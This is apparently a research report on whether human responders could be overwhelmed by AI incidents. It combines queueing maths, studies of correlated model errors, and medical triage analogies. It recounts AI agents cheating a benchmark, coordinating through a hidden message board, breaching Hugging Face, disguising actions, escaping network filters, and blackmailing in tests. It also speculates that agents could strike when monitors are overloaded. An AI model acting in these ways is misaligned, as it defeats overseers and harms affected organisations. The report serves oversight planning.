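1. How do failures coincide? The overload argument needs frequent clusters by chance, the keep-up view expects a manageable flow, and Christiano's argument suggests that the worst surges will come from failures that affect one another.

2. How much work does each failure take? The keep-up view expects most to be minor, while the overload argument needs enough of them to require scarce specialists.

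3. How does the response get worse when there are too many cases? Responders might postpone minor cases and give urgent ones the usual care. They might also begin to make mistakes on the urgent ones.

4. Do failures grow while they wait? The answer may differ between an agent that is already switched off and a copy that is still running.

5. Can capacity expand in time? Narayanan and Kapoor put their hopes in better tools and investment in resilience, and Barak in a fixed share of computing power. All of these would have to arrive before the surge, and investigators may take longer to train than agents take to install.

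6. Is there a blunt remedy? The obvious candidate is a general shutdown, and its cost depends on how far people rely on the systems. Christiano warned in 2019 that reducing dependence on fragile machines might itself be very expensive. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he went further and imagined a world that had handed its work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them from taking it back.

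## How often unconnected failures would coincide

If failures really are unconnected, it is possible to calculate how often they should coincide. Suppose organisations run 10,000 AI systems, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of a failure that needs a response team. On average, there will be one incident a day. The number on any particular day follows the Poisson distribution, a standard description of rare events that happen independently. If λ is the average number per day, the chance of exactly k incidents on one day is

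λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. With an average of one, about 37% of days have no incidents, another 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. The chance of ten or more on the same day is about 1 in 9 million, so it should happen roughly once in 25,000 years.

The combined failures of many systems are close to a Poisson process if each system contributes a small part of the total and no failure makes another more likely. This holds even if a hospital's agent fails ten times as often as a freight company's, or if some systems fail at fairly regular intervals.

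### Bad luck and rising averages

Chance surges become smaller, relative to the average, as the number of incidents grows. The standard deviation of a Poisson count, which measures how far the count typically strays from its average, is the square root of that average. At an average of one incident a day, the standard deviation is one, and a day with two or more incidents comes about once in four days. At an average of 100 a day, the standard deviation is ten, and a day with 150 or more should come less than once in a thousand years.

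This weakens one version of the overload argument. If a large pool of responders can comfortably handle the average number of independent failures, chance will rarely overwhelm it. The danger comes from a rising average, as organisations install more systems or give them riskier work. If the average were 20 incidents a week, a week with 40 or more would happen by chance about once in 360 years. If such a week did occur, a higher average or a connection between the failures would be a more likely explanation than chance. The same test applies to any apparent cluster, such as the outages of November 2026, although people also tend to notice clusters and forget the quiet weeks between them.

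Some records of real incidents fit the Poisson pattern, in which the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the average. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. The monthly counts came close to this pattern, with an average of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75. Deepfake incidents were more clustered, with a variance 1.85 times the average, which the researchers attribute to one famous case setting off a wave of attention.

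One of their models estimated that self-driving incidents became about 44% more frequent every three years. The rate per mile driven in California showed no clear increase, which suggests that incidents became more frequent because there was more driving. However, all these counts come from a database of media reports, and the self-driving counts barely tracked the collision reports that companies must file in California, so the figures may reflect news coverage as much as failures.

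Cyber security incidents do not always arrive this evenly. *Malware in the Future?* (2017) examined the cyber events that analysts detected over 366 weeks and found a variance about 15 times the average. Attackers may run campaigns, and analysts may look harder in some months than in others, so neither the events nor their discovery need be independent.

### Waiting times as teams get busier

Even independent incidents can face long waits if responders have little spare capacity. Suppose there are ten teams and each incident takes a team five days on average, so together they can handle two incidents a day. The Erlang C formula, which telephone engineers use to work out how long callers wait for an operator, applies here.

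Let c be the number of teams, and let a be the number of teams that the incoming work would keep busy on average (the arrival rate times the handling time). Then calculate two quantities:

S = 1 + a + a²÷2! + … + a^(c−1)÷(c−1)!

Q = (a^c ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a)

The chance that a new incident has to wait is Q ÷ (S + Q). The average wait in days is this chance divided by the spare capacity in incidents per day. At 80% utilisation, for example, a is 8, S is about 2,136 and Q is about 1,479, so the chance of waiting is 41%. Spare capacity is 0.4 incidents a day, so the average wait is about one day.

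| Utilisation | Incidents per day | Chance of having to wait | Average wait | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 4% | 0.04 days | Almost none |
| 80% | 1.6 | 41% | 1.0 days | 1.6 incidents |
| 90% | 1.8 | 67% | 3.3 days | 6 incidents |
| 95% | 1.9 | 83% | 8.3 days | 16 incidents |
| 110% | 2.2 | Nearly certain in time | Grows without limit | Grows by 18 incidents in 90 days |

Going from 80% to 95% of capacity takes only about two more incidents a week, but it makes the average wait eight times as long. Teams cannot save idle time from a quiet week for a busy one, so they need substantial slack to absorb ordinary variation. At 110% of capacity, the teams fall behind by 0.2 incidents a day once they are all busy, and the backlog keeps growing until fewer incidents arrive or more teams become available.

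The waits in the table are long-run averages. At 95% utilisation, ten teams that started with no backlog could take more than a year to approach the 8-day average, so managers who looked only at the first few months might think they had enough staff.

The formula also assumes that incidents arrive as a Poisson process, that handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short cases and a few long ones), and that any free team can take the next case. Triage would let urgent cases go first, but the others would wait longer unless triage also reduced the total work.

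Uneven handling times make the waits worse. As a rule of thumb, the average wait is the Erlang C figure multiplied by

(1 + v²) ÷ 2

where v is the standard deviation of the handling times divided by their average. If every incident took exactly five days, v would be zero and the waits would halve. Now suppose that nine incidents in ten take two days and the tenth takes 32. The average is still five days, but the waits roughly double, to about two days at 80% utilisation and more than 17 at 95%. A few very long investigations can therefore hold up many easy cases.

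Whether the teams can share work matters even more. If ten companies have one team each and never share them, the average wait at 80% utilisation is 20 days instead of one, because one team may be idle while another's cases pile up. Bad luck can also be a serious problem for small groups of scarce specialists. Two forensic teams that each need six working days per case, as in the earlier example of four failures in a fortnight, would keep clients waiting two working days on average even if they were busy only half the time.

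### Four ways that failures stop being independent

Many systems may run on the same model or code. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the examples of hundreds of coding assistants on one foundation model and a group of medical triage assistants that depend on one clinical model. Each agent may look acceptable on its own while the group carries more risk than the institution can tolerate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which is about insurance for AI agents, points out that when a developer withdraws a popular model, the risks facing many businesses may change at once, even if the model has no bug. It also notes that developers keep several families of models with different weaknesses, which should limit how many systems fail together.

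Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, makes a stronger claim in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. He argues that whether the first advanced AI system is aligned will be highly correlated with whether all later ones are. If he is right, serious misalignment would seldom be confined to a few systems. But companies may adapt the same base model in very different ways and give it different permissions, so a shared flaw might appear at different times.

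An outside shock can affect systems that share no code. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated financial market in which AI agents traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. With ordinary market commentary, the agents brought the price closer to the asset's true value. But they destabilised the market when they all received commentary that unanimously and falsely claimed the value estimate was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. This was a severe test, because the commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower figure.

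Failures can also spread through messages or software. Suppose that each incident causes r further incidents on average. If r is less than 1, each original failure leads to a total of

1 ÷ (1 − r)

incidents. With r at 0.5, one original failure a day becomes two incidents a day, which would take up the whole capacity of the ten teams. If r reaches 1, there is no limit on the average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that errors can pass between agents in this way.

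The last possibility is that systems misbehave when they can see that responders are busy. An agent that would break a rule only if it expected to get away with it could watch a public status page for reports of delays. A thousand such agents might act in the same week without communicating, much as Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to exploit a moment of weakness. This strategic version is hypothetical. In a more mundane version, a company may let its agents go ahead if nobody answers a request for approval within an hour, so they take more unchecked actions when staff are overstretched.

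In both versions, the backlog itself produces incidents. If the ten teams are at 80% utilisation and each waiting case adds 0.02 incidents a day, arrivals equal capacity once 20 cases are waiting. A larger backlog will tend to keep growing even if the original cause of the delay has gone.

### One bad day a year

A single shared event can greatly change the outcome for the 10,000 systems in the example. Suppose they still have one independent failure a day between them, but once a year a bad update makes 1% of them fail on the same day. This adds 100 incidents to the usual 365, raising the average to about 1.3 a day. The ten teams are then busy 64% of the time, which looks comfortable. If all 465 incidents arrived independently, the average wait for a team would be about 0.2 days.

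If 100 of the year's incidents arrive together, the teams can finish two a day while one new incident comes in, so the backlog shrinks by one a day and takes about three months to clear. The average wait across all the year's incidents is then roughly ten days, which is longer than the wait at 95% utilisation when failures are independent.

It would be hard to discover this danger by comparing systems in pairs. On a scale where 0 means that two systems' failures are unrelated and 1 means that they always fail together, the correlation between any two of these systems is about 0.002. But for N systems with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the daily count is larger than under independence by a factor of

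1 + (N − 1) × ρ

With 10,000 systems, a correlation of 0.002 makes the variance more than 20 times as large. Ross and colleagues derive a similar result for the average behaviour of a group of agents. As the group grows, differences between individual agents cancel out, leaving the behaviour they share.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using models from different developers is less of a defence against coinciding failures than it might seem, at least on tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% of the time on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they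 would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

Models agreed more on their mistakes if they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers allowed for these factors. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, with no publicly stated relationship between them.

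Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate job applicants from their CVs. In a simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if each firm had chosen independently at random. Using different models therefore did not give applicants 20 independent chances, though some agreement is reasonable because some applicants are less suitable than others.

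Accurate models naturally agree more often, because they get the same questions right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that corrects for this:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that two models agree no more often than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would by chance. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Scores were higher in the more accurate groups, so the models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities improved. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

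Later work suggests that the simpler comparisons exaggerate the problem, because some wrong answers are tempting and two models may choose one for the same reason two unrelated students would. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models on ten sets of test questions and allowed for how attractive each wrong answer was to the other models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged about 0.17 for pairs whose writing had the most patterns in common and 0.09 for pairs with the fewest. This correction may go too far, because it would count a misconception shared by all 38 models as just another tempting answer. Still, the results suggest that the excess over chance is modest and that some pairs of models are more independent than others.

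The figures are higher for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) is more useful here because it compares copies of one model with a mix of models. The average correlation was 0.68 between agents running on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different models. By its calculation, ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents on different models to about 2.2.

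Taking a majority vote among models may not correct their errors, because different models can make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were right were sometimes outvoted.

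Experiments with computer programs come closer to the work that agents do. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defence program separately. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using five coding-agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed an initial screening. The researchers then ran each program on a million test cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of these cases, while about 115 such cases would be expected if the failures were independent.

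Many of the errors came from the same geometrical mistake. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but several agents, working in different languages, calculated the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger. Even so, majority voting among groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The experiment covered only one task, and the earlier experiment with human programmers suggests that some shared mistakes come from the difficulty of the task and would occur whoever did the work.

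There is also evidence that models don't always become more alike as they improve. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by the same model tended to fail on the same inputs, but stronger models had more distinctive failure patterns than weaker ones. This conflicts with the trend Goel and colleagues found in multiple-choice tests, so the effect of capability may depend on the task.

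### From test errors to misbehaviour

All these studies are weak evidence about whether deployed systems would misbehave in the same week. A test gives every model the same question at the same time. A hospital's agent and a bank's agent may share a weakness but meet the situation that exposes it months apart, unless, for example, a news story or an update brings it to both at once. The studies are therefore better evidence of how widely a shock might spread than of how often one would occur.

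A wrong answer is also a different kind of failure from deleting a file or bypassing a restriction, which depends partly on an agent's instructions, tools and permissions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which models from several developers acted as agents with conflicting goals in a fictional company. Models from every developer sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked confidential information, even though they performed well on ordinary safety tests.

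This suggests that different models can share a tendency to misbehave under pressure but may do so in different ways. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) compared how models responded to two kinds of pressure, loyalty to someone else's interests and self-preservation. Overall violation rates were similar, at 75% and 73%. Some model families tended to break the rules openly while others used roundabout methods, and these tendencies reversed between the two scenarios. Both experiments put the agents in artificial situations designed to encourage misbehavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that evidence of correlated failures in deployed systems "remains limited".

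### The trade-off between surges and repairs

Independent failures rarely arrive in a surge, but they can't share a repair. A common cause makes surges more likely, but it also means that one diagnosis can serve every victim, as the example of the forty organisations showed. In the case of the bad update, suppose that each five-day incident takes four days to diagnose and one to clean up locally. With five teams busy on the daily incidents, the other five could diagnose the shared fault once and clean up all hundred failures in about 24 days instead of 100.

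The saving depends on somebody recognising the common cause early. If the five free teams each take a different case and don't share their findings, they may all spend four days finding the same fault. The number of systems the update reaches also matters. If it affected 10% of them instead of 1%, the local clean-up alone would occupy the five teams for 200 days.

With a greater variety of models, each repair fixes fewer cases, but performance need not be worse. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give conflicting predictions about individual cases.

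The worst case is a surge of failures that no single repair can fix. The coding agents' circle mistake shows how this could happen, because the mistake has one explanation but somebody still has to correct each program that contains it. Similarly, if agents from a dozen developers had similar weaknesses, a false news story might cause them all to misbehave on the same day. No developer could fix the problem by withdrawing one update, and the agents might need a dozen separate repairs.

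## How much work one AI incident took in 2026

The waiting times in the earlier examples depend on the assumption that each incident takes a team five or six days. The incidents of 2026 are a first chance to check that assumption. The best documented is the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI and a group of outside investigators both published long accounts of it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

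OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. On 8 July it began launching tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow a working attack. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, the shared store from which they installed software packages.

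In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files from the roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how ExploitGym scored their answers. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

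For responders, this was one incident with 700 participants. The attack shows how much work one serious incident can cause, but not how often unrelated systems fail together, because these agents were cooperating. Their coordination added to the work, since investigators had to trace what each agent had asked others to do.

### What OpenAI's responders had to do

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. The main dates in OpenAI's account are these:

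| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to agents using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advise that the test can continue. |
| 5–6 July | Artifactory has crashed. Responders find that agents had gained administrator control, and rebuild it. |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
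| 19 July | Another alert. Responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved. |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last known version of the main model involved. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports. |

The first two responses were fast but not thorough enough. In early July, responders closed the route the agents had used and had the system running again within about a day, but those leading incident response still did not understand the importance of the message board. OpenAI says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This misunderstanding suggests a failure of judgement more than a shortage of people, so it is not an example of saturation. But it shows that a short handling time can mean work was left unfinished.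 Still, stopping the June test might not have prevented the attack, because the agents later found a different flaw in the rebuilt system.

The full response was much larger. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They began rebuilding a cluster of machines, a database and the storage systems. On 23 July they reported that they had shut down everything running on the main model's family. They then found one more version, which they shut down six days later. OpenAI also used AI tools to review millions of past training and test runs to learn how the behaviour had developed.

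OpenAI describes this as a whole-of-company response, with teams reporting regularly to executives. There seems to be no public count of the hours they spent. The incident also created work for at least seven other organisations. Hugging Face ran its own response, JFrog had to patch its Artifactory software, and the cloud company Modal confirmed that its platform was intact. OpenAI also brought in outside lawyers, CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

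### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

The outside inquiry is easier to measure. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the first visit, they had only about 285 transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI later supplied a fuller set, and the investigators revised their conclusions substantially each time they returned. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

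By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, roughly three-quarters of a word. Even at one million tokens per transcript, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than thirty years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI provided free computing credits, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript.

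The AI agents helping the investigators were unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of these errors for a while. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, often without highlighting the most important findings, and tended to accept the attackers' own view of their actions. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

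The investigators also could not rule out that their AI assistants were lying. The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Still, Wijk and colleagues say that without AI, an inquiry like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

The investigators had to work on the evidence before they could interpret it. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators had to build a way to estimate the times. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had disguised some of their actions, although the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. Some records were incomplete because containers had reset during the attack.

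This effort covered a narrow set of questions. The investigators agreed with OpenAI to examine what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they cooperated, mostly between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine how far the intruders had got into the systems, whether the safeguards were adequate, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the planned repairs would work. OpenAI's report ran to 37 pages and the outside investigators' to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and each group wrote its report without fully checking the other's claims.

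The earlier example of four failures in a fortnight allowed one team six working days per case. These three people also happened to spend six working days on site, but they covered only part of one investigation and left containment and repair to others. Later inquiries may take less work, because investigators can reuse their methods and companies may keep better records. This case was also exceptional, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the most severe the company had seen.

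### A case that took less than three hours to stop

OpenAI contained another incident, on 20 September, much more quickly. A research model in training got round its network filters and contacted a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic kill switch then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

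People responded quickly, but the equipment was slow. Staff who expected to confirm an automatic shutdown had to carry one out themselves, and a single team could do that for only a few runs at once. OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models, so stopping the run was a small part of the total response.

After the July attack, OpenAI set a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. This rule partly answers the overload argument, because when too many alarms arrive at once, the company should lose research time but avoid harm, provided the pause works. OpenAI also says that, in a test on past data, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

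### Why cases stay open for months

News of many incidents takes far longer to reach the people affected. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Unless the agency noticed the intruders itself, it could not begin responding until September.

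Those 84 days include the time before OpenAI discovered what had happened, so they don't measure handling time. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a wider count by Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products. As of 30 October, Manifold had listed 59 publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days, which also includes time before discovery. A company may spend part of that time investigating, part fixing the flaw, and part deciding what to admit.

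The 59 cases took place between July 2025 and September 2026, about four a month. If each needed one team for six days, they would keep slightly more than one team busy. The publicly recorded cases alone therefore come nowhere near exhausting the human capacity to respond. But companies fully disclosed the root cause in just 24% of the cases, and the exact model and version in 12%, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether two failures had a common cause.

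One reason for the delays is the amount of material to search. Altman said OpenAI had been slower than it would have liked partly because it was working through "petabytes of agent activity logs", as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports. A petabyte is a million gigabytes. He also mentioned the need to work with the organisations affected. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Software can do most of this searching, but the company has to do the search even if there is nothing to find.

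Searching old records also uncovers more incidents to investigate. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack found further incidents, which it then had to investigate, according to a Reuters report carried by Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper. A source described them as limited in scope and said the agents were not believed to have left OpenAI's own network. OpenAI and Anthropic later admitted that their known incidents had gone further than they first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. A serious incident can therefore bring a surge of old cases, which should end once investigators have searched the old records.

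### What the work displaced

The responders left other work, some of which was also meant to keep AI safe. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely and did not automatically restart even its lower-risk cyber tests. It temporarily cut off outside network access for every task in the affected research environment, including tasks unrelated to the attack. It also stopped training and using the research model that had led the attack and the models derived from it.

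Anthropic made similar choices. It said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, also mentions stronger security procedures and organisational changes. The incidents had begun in misconfigured cyber evaluations, so halting them was a sensible way to contain the problem. But developers use such tests to find out what their models can do, and a long halt would leave them knowing less about the next model.

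Moving engineers from other work lets a company respond to one large incident with far more people than its incident team contains, which supports the view that responders would keep up. But if two more incidents of this size had occurred in August, OpenAI would have had to take people from the first investigation or from running its products. Both companies also have unusually many people with the relevant skills. A hospital group in the same position would have few AI specialists to move.

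### Tens of thousands of reported incidents

In September, Mills (2026) reported a much larger number in *Scoop*, written for the news outlet Axios. OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models had escaped sandboxes, hijacked websites, set up message boards and tried to avoid monitors. Mills's sources expected the total to grow, but there appears to be no newer count.

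This figure needs a good deal of caution because the sources were unnamed and combined real use with internal tests, including some in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. The count also included failed attempts, and most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. In one set of experiments cited by Mills, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 could complete the task only by escaping its sandbox, and it tried to do so in 1.5% of runs. With hundreds of thousands of test runs, even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a very large count.

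Many of these cases would not be AI incidents in the sense used here, because nobody has to respond when a sandbox blocks an escape attempt as intended. They are closer to the alarms a security team receives every day.

The number is even weaker evidence of independent failures. It comes mainly from two developers, whose models share training methods and test environments, so a single fault may have caused thousands of cases. In ExploitGym, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have prevented much of the cheating without anyone having to investigate each agent. Some people at OpenAI expect later incidents to be less severe for similar reasons, although other executives and researchers told Mills they had limited confidence that companies could prevent all problematic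 behaviour.

### What it would take to investigate 1% of them

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the work these incidents would need, so this report makes its own, which is very rough. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. If 1% of them, or 200, deserve a full investigation, and those 200 arose over four months (about 85 working days), there were an average of 2.4 new cases per working day. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack took three people six days, and the table shows what happens if a typical case needs less or more work than that.

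| Work per case | Team-days per case | Team-days for 200 cases | Teams needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the outside inquiry | 0.6 | 120 | 1.4 |
| The same as the outside inquiry | 6 | 1,200 | 14 |
| The outside inquiry plus five times as much work by the company | 36 | 7,200 | 85 |

The last column leaves no slack, so the real numbers would have to be higher. The multiplier of five in the last row is a guess, since OpenAI's own hours are not public.

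Two developers could surely find the four or five people in the first row. The second row requires 42 investigators who can interpret agent transcripts, plus $80 million in computing credits at $400,000 a case. The third requires about 250 people. Most of the 200 cases would probably be closer to the first row than the second, because few would involve hundreds of agents. Wijk and colleagues say simpler incidents are easier to investigate by hand. On these figures, the developers' own incidents look manageable unless a substantial share of them resemble the Hugging Face attack.

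However, somebody first has to decide which 200 cases deserve attention. OpenAI now allows half an hour for ruling out a false alarm. If one responder spent that long on each of the 20,000 cases, the sorting would take 1,250 eight-hour days, about a third of the 3,600 person-days needed for 200 inquiries on the scale of the outside one. The sorting would also have to be accurate. On 27 June, responders looked at the message board that later agents recreated for the attack, and they let the test continue.

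## How the quality of response falls above capacity in mass-casualty medicine

Queueing formulas give the time cases wait and assume that every case gets the same treatment once its turn comes, but overstretched people may hurry, skip checks or start with the wrong case. Whether their work gets slowly worse or suddenly collapses matters for the overload argument. Emergency medicine probably has the best evidence on this, because hospitals record how many patients die under different workloads.

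### Need against resources

In *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, the surgeon Eric Frykberg (2002) distinguishes a mass-casualty event from a typical weekend at a city trauma centre. On such a weekend, the centre's existing staff treat many injured people, even if they are under strain. In a mass-casualty event, the victims are so numerous, or their injuries so severe or unusual, that local medical resources can't fully handle them.

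The number of victims that exceeds medical capacity depends on who is there to respond. During the Battle of the Somme in July 1916, British army medical staff saw 26,675 wounded in 24 hours and still handled them in an orderly way, which Frykberg attributes to training and preparation. A tiny fraction of that number could overwhelm an ordinary town. The OECD's definition of an AI disaster also depends on who is there to respond.

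The aim of treatment also changes, from doing everything possible for each patient to saving as many people as possible. Frykberg lists four standard categories of patient. "Immediate" patients need treatment at once, for example for a blocked airway. "Delayed" patients, such as those with an open fracture of the arm, can safely wait. "Minimal" patients are the walking wounded. "Expectant" patients have such severe injuries that treating them would endanger others with a better chance of survival, so doctors leave them untreated, even though some might have lived. Who counts as expectant depends on the number of casualties and the resources available, so a patient who would get surgery for a head injury on a quiet day might get no treatment after a bombing.

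### How START sorts patients

Rescuers need a quick way to put people into these categories. One widely used method is START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which a hospital and a fire department in California developed in the 1980s. A rescuer spends up to a minute on each patient and stops at the first step that gives an answer:

1. Ask everyone who can walk to move to a separate area. These patients are "minor".
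2. Check whether the patient is breathing. If not, open the airway. A patient who then starts breathing is "immediate", and one who does not is dead or expectant.
3. Count the breaths. More than 30 a minute means "immediate".
4. Check the circulation. If there is no pulse at the wrist, or colour takes more than two seconds to return to a pressed fingernail, the patient is "immediate".
5. Give a simple command, such as "squeeze my hand". A patient who can't follow it is "immediate", and one who can is "delayed".

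The rescuer doesn't need to diagnose anyone. Treatment at this stage is limited to quick measures, such as pressing on a heavily bleeding wound.

Doctors without such a method tend to help whoever is nearest. Wang and Wu (2016) describe this in *Problems in the management of mass casualties in the Tianjin explosion*. Many doctors and rescuers in the Chinese city had no training in triage. They treated the first patients they met and tried to cure them completely, when opening airways and stopping bleeding could have saved more lives. The forensic firm in the earlier example of four failures in a fortnight did something similar when it took cases in the order the calls came in.

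### Conventional, contingency and crisis care

Hospitals also plan for changes in the care itself. The critical-care physician Sameer Kadri sets out three levels in his slides, *Nearly 1 in 4 COVID-19 deaths potentially attributable to surge-strained hospitals* (2021). The last row of the table is an invented equivalent for AI incidents.

| | Conventional | Contingency | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
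| Standard of care | Usual | Different methods, but much the same result | Lower than usual |
| Space | Usual wards | Other patient areas, such as surgical recovery rooms | Places not meant for patients, such as a car park |
| Staff | Usual roles | Extra duties | Work outside their own field |
| Supplies | Usual | Saved and adapted | Severely short, and moved to where they do most good |
| AI incidents | A specialist investigates each case fully | A general security team follows a specialist's checklist | Teams switch systems off and close cases without finding the cause |

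Contingency care lets a hospital exceed its normal capacity with little harm to patients, but it is hard to tell when this has stopped working. In the same set of slides, the physician John Hick calls the line between contingency and crisis "very blurry" and notes a reluctance to acknowledge the situation. In *The Steep Costs of Operating Under Crisis Standards of Care* (2021), Kadri says that many hospitals practised crisis care during the pandemic, whether or not their states had declared it. He associates crisis care with medication errors, exhausted staff and stricter criteria for admitting patients.

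Some of the decline in quality is deliberate. Frykberg recommends "minimal acceptable care" while casualties are still arriving, with short operations, very few X-rays or blood tests, and no CT scans. Doctors reassess everyone more fully when the flow subsides. A hospital that kept its usual standard for the first patients would have no room for later ones.

### A simulated hospital under rising load

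In *How does casualty load affect trauma care in urban bombing incidents?* (2005), Asher Hirshberg and colleagues built a computer model from the disaster plan of an American trauma centre. They tested it with simulated casualties based on 223 patients from 22 bombings, all treated at one Israeli hospital. The model assigned staff and facilities to the casualties, then scored each critical patient's care on six variables reflecting who was on the trauma team and which facilities the team could use.

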